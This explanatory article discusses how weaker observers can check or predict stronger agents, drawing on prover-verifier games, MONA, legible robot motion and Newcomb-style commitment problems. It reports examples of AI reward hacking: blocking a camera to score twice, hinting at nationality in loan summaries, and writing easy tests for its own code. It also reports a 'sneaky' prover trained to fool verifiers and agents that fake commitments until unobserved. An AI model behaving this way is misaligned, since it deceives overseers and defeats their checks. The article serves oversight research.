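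Jiao and colleagues also trained the model alone with a penalty for departing from the weaker model's probabilities, like the one in KL-regularized search. A weak penalty made little difference, while a strong one made the model more predictable but cut its score to 50.2% alone and 49.2% with the partner. The penalty applies to every departure from the weaker model, including useful ones, whereas tandem training discourages a departure only if the pair then tends to fail.

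### Answers that are easier to check

A weaker observer may not need to predict an answer if it can check the answer afterwards. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to write solutions that smaller models could check. The method goes through several rounds:

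1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewards it for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

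The researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as before training, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points, the difference between accuracies of 60% and 80%.

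Kim and Lee avoided almost all of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The first finds the answer, and the second, the translator, keeps that answer but rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The first model alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the two together were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs, as in the earlier method, was right only 22.3% of the time.

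Part of that difference may instead arise because the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. But their result suggests that the tax comes mostly from making a model think in the same words it uses to explain.

### Steps an overseer would approve

Checking the final answer doesn't help if the observer can't tell whether the outcome is good. In reinforcement learning, an agent may score highly without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

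Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action according to

reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + how useful the overseer expects the action to be.

In one of the paper's tests, an agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking push with the extra point that comes later, so the agent learns the trick. Under MONA, that push earns no immediate reward and no approval. The overseer doesn't have to know about the trick, as long as it sees no reason to approve the push.

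In another test, a language model first summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used its summaries to decide on them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA, it scored about as high as it could without using nationality.

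The reward an agent loses when trained with MONA may be reward that its designers didn't want it to earn. In a programming experiment, the agent wrote tests for its own code, and ordinary training taught it to write easy ones. The agent trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it didn't write.

MONA can also keep an agent from learning good moves. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts didn't see its point at the time. They don't recommend the method for present systems, whose mistakes are less dangerous. They still think an agent trained this way could be much better than people at its task. The overseer only has to recognize a good step, which is often easier than finding one, so the agent's choices can still be hard to predict.

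The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based it on results, the loan model began hinting at nationality again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the overseer in the box-pushing test with a program that had learned to give approval. The resulting agents fell short at the task itself, but they had less training than the original ones, so more training might close the gap.

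### Showing the goal before the path

Sometimes a partner needs to know only what the agent is trying to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a robot's movement can be easy to understand. A movement is *predictable* if someone who knows the goal would expect it, and *legible* if someone watching can quickly work out the goal.

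Suppose a robot is about to reach for one of two cups. Observers expect it to start straight ahead 80% of the time if it wants the right-hand cup and 60% if it wants the left-hand one. They expect it to start with a wide swing to the right 10% of the time if it wants the right-hand cup and 1% if it wants the left-hand one. If both cups are equally likely, the probability that the robot wants the right-hand cup is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, after a straight start and 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, after a wide swing. The swing is much less predictable but more legible, meaning that it better reveals which cup the robot wants.

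Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows a robot arm exaggerating its reach in this way, and compares the motion to those in Disney films. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer, but too much left people less confident about what the goal was.

An agent can make its goal clear without the disadvantages of making its exact moves predictable. For example, it is obvious that Deep Blue is trying to win, even when its next move is not obvious.

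### A predictor that pays to be right

In Newcomb's problem, a player can gain a lot of money by being predictable. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

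| Player's choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both gives $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so tend to leave rich. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, they get $1,000,000 × *p* on average, while people who take both get $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. Taking one box does better on average when *p* is above 50.05%.

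Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) argues that taking one box is better if the player believes the predictor's information almost settles what the player will do, and taking both is better if the player believes it doesn't reduce the predictor's uncertainty enough.

The problem usually assumes that the predictor is extremely capable. In a version called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, which *Example decision theory problem* set out in 2011, the agent is the more capable one. Its reasoning can go as follows:

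1. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program, so it can find out whether the closed box is full.
2. If the box is full, taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of $0.
4. The agent therefore takes both in either case.
5. The predictor can't reproduce all of the agent's calculations, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the box empty.

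The agent ends up with $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes only the closed box gives up the $1,000 in the open one but gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can read the program in full and foresee its choice. The agent therefore loses $999,000 by having the extra computing power that would let a contrarian agent defeat its predictor.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* restates the problem for programs that reason by proving theorems. The stronger agent can prove that taking one box would pay $0, but can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000. One commenter granted that taking both boxes might be correct, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's system of reasoning is free of contradictions, but was still worried that the agent could prove only the $0 outcome.

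LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several discussions of how to solve the problem. One proposal is *policy selection*, in which the agent chooses early on how it will respond to anything it works out later. Before running the predictor's program, it can see that the rule "take one box whatever the simulation shows" leads to a full box. It then follows this rule even after it has seen that the box is full and that it could take another $1,000. Deciding when to choose is difficult, because the agent may pick a bad rule if it commits before thinking enough, but will already know what the predictor did if it waits too long.

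Another proposal, *asymptotic decision theory*, compares strategies by how well they do in the long run over a series of similar problems. This avoids relying on a single proof about one choice, but it needs a suitable series of problems, and doing well in the long run doesn't guarantee a good choice in a particular case.

Some people doubt that the problem is a fair test of decision-making. On one common view, such a test is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent would choose, not on how it reaches the choice. Two agents might both take one box, but if the predictor can follow only one agent's reasoning, only that agent will find the money. One reply is that people are often treated the same way. A bank that can't make sense of someone's accounts may refuse them a loan they would have repaid.

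### Lasting and temporary commitments

An agent that benefits from being predictable also benefits from seeming predictable. Suppose one program always takes one box, while another does so only until it confirms that the money is in place, and then takes both. If the confirmation takes longer than the predictor can simulate, the predictor may see no difference between the two programs. A weaker observer may therefore be unable to tell a lasting commitment from a temporary one.

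Whether this ruins the arrangement depends on how well the observer can tell them apart. Let *h* be the chance that it fills the box for an agent with a lasting commitment, and *g* the chance that it does so for a pretender. The committed agent gets $1,000,000 × *h* on average, and the pretender $1,000,000 × *g* + $1,000. A lasting commitment pays better if

*h* − *g* > 0.001.

An honest commitment can pay off even if the observer is often wrong. If the observer fills the box for 60% of committed agents and 40% of pretenders, committed agents average $600,000 and pretenders average $401,000. But if it can't tell them apart at all, *h* equals *g* and the pretender is always $1,000 ahead. An observer that realizes this has no reason to trust either of them.

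Kirchner and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how weak an observer can be. A verifier whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's became harder to fool over the rounds. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the method failed. The researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they also suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all. Their verifiers judged solutions to math problems with known answers, which is probably easier than judging what an agent will do once nobody can stop it.

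The observer can refuse to trust any agent whose commitment it can't verify. This protects the observer from agents that fake a commitment, but it also excludes honest agents that are too complicated to follow. Those honest agents have a reason to simplify themselves, perhaps by handing the choice to a short program that the observer can read. The observer still has to be sure that the program controls the choice and that the agent can't override it.

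With a deposit, the observer would not need to understand the agent as well. If the agent puts down $2,000 that it forfeits by taking both boxes, taking both leaves it $1,000 worse off than taking one. The observer then only has to predict that the agent prefers more money to less, which it can do without following the agent's reasoning. But someone must be able to see what the agent did and keep the deposit if it took both boxes, and the arrangement fails if the agent can gain more than $1,000 elsewhere by breaking its word.

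A record of kept promises is weaker evidence, because an agent that has passed up $10 a thousand times may be committed to keeping its promises or may be waiting for a chance to take $1,000,000.
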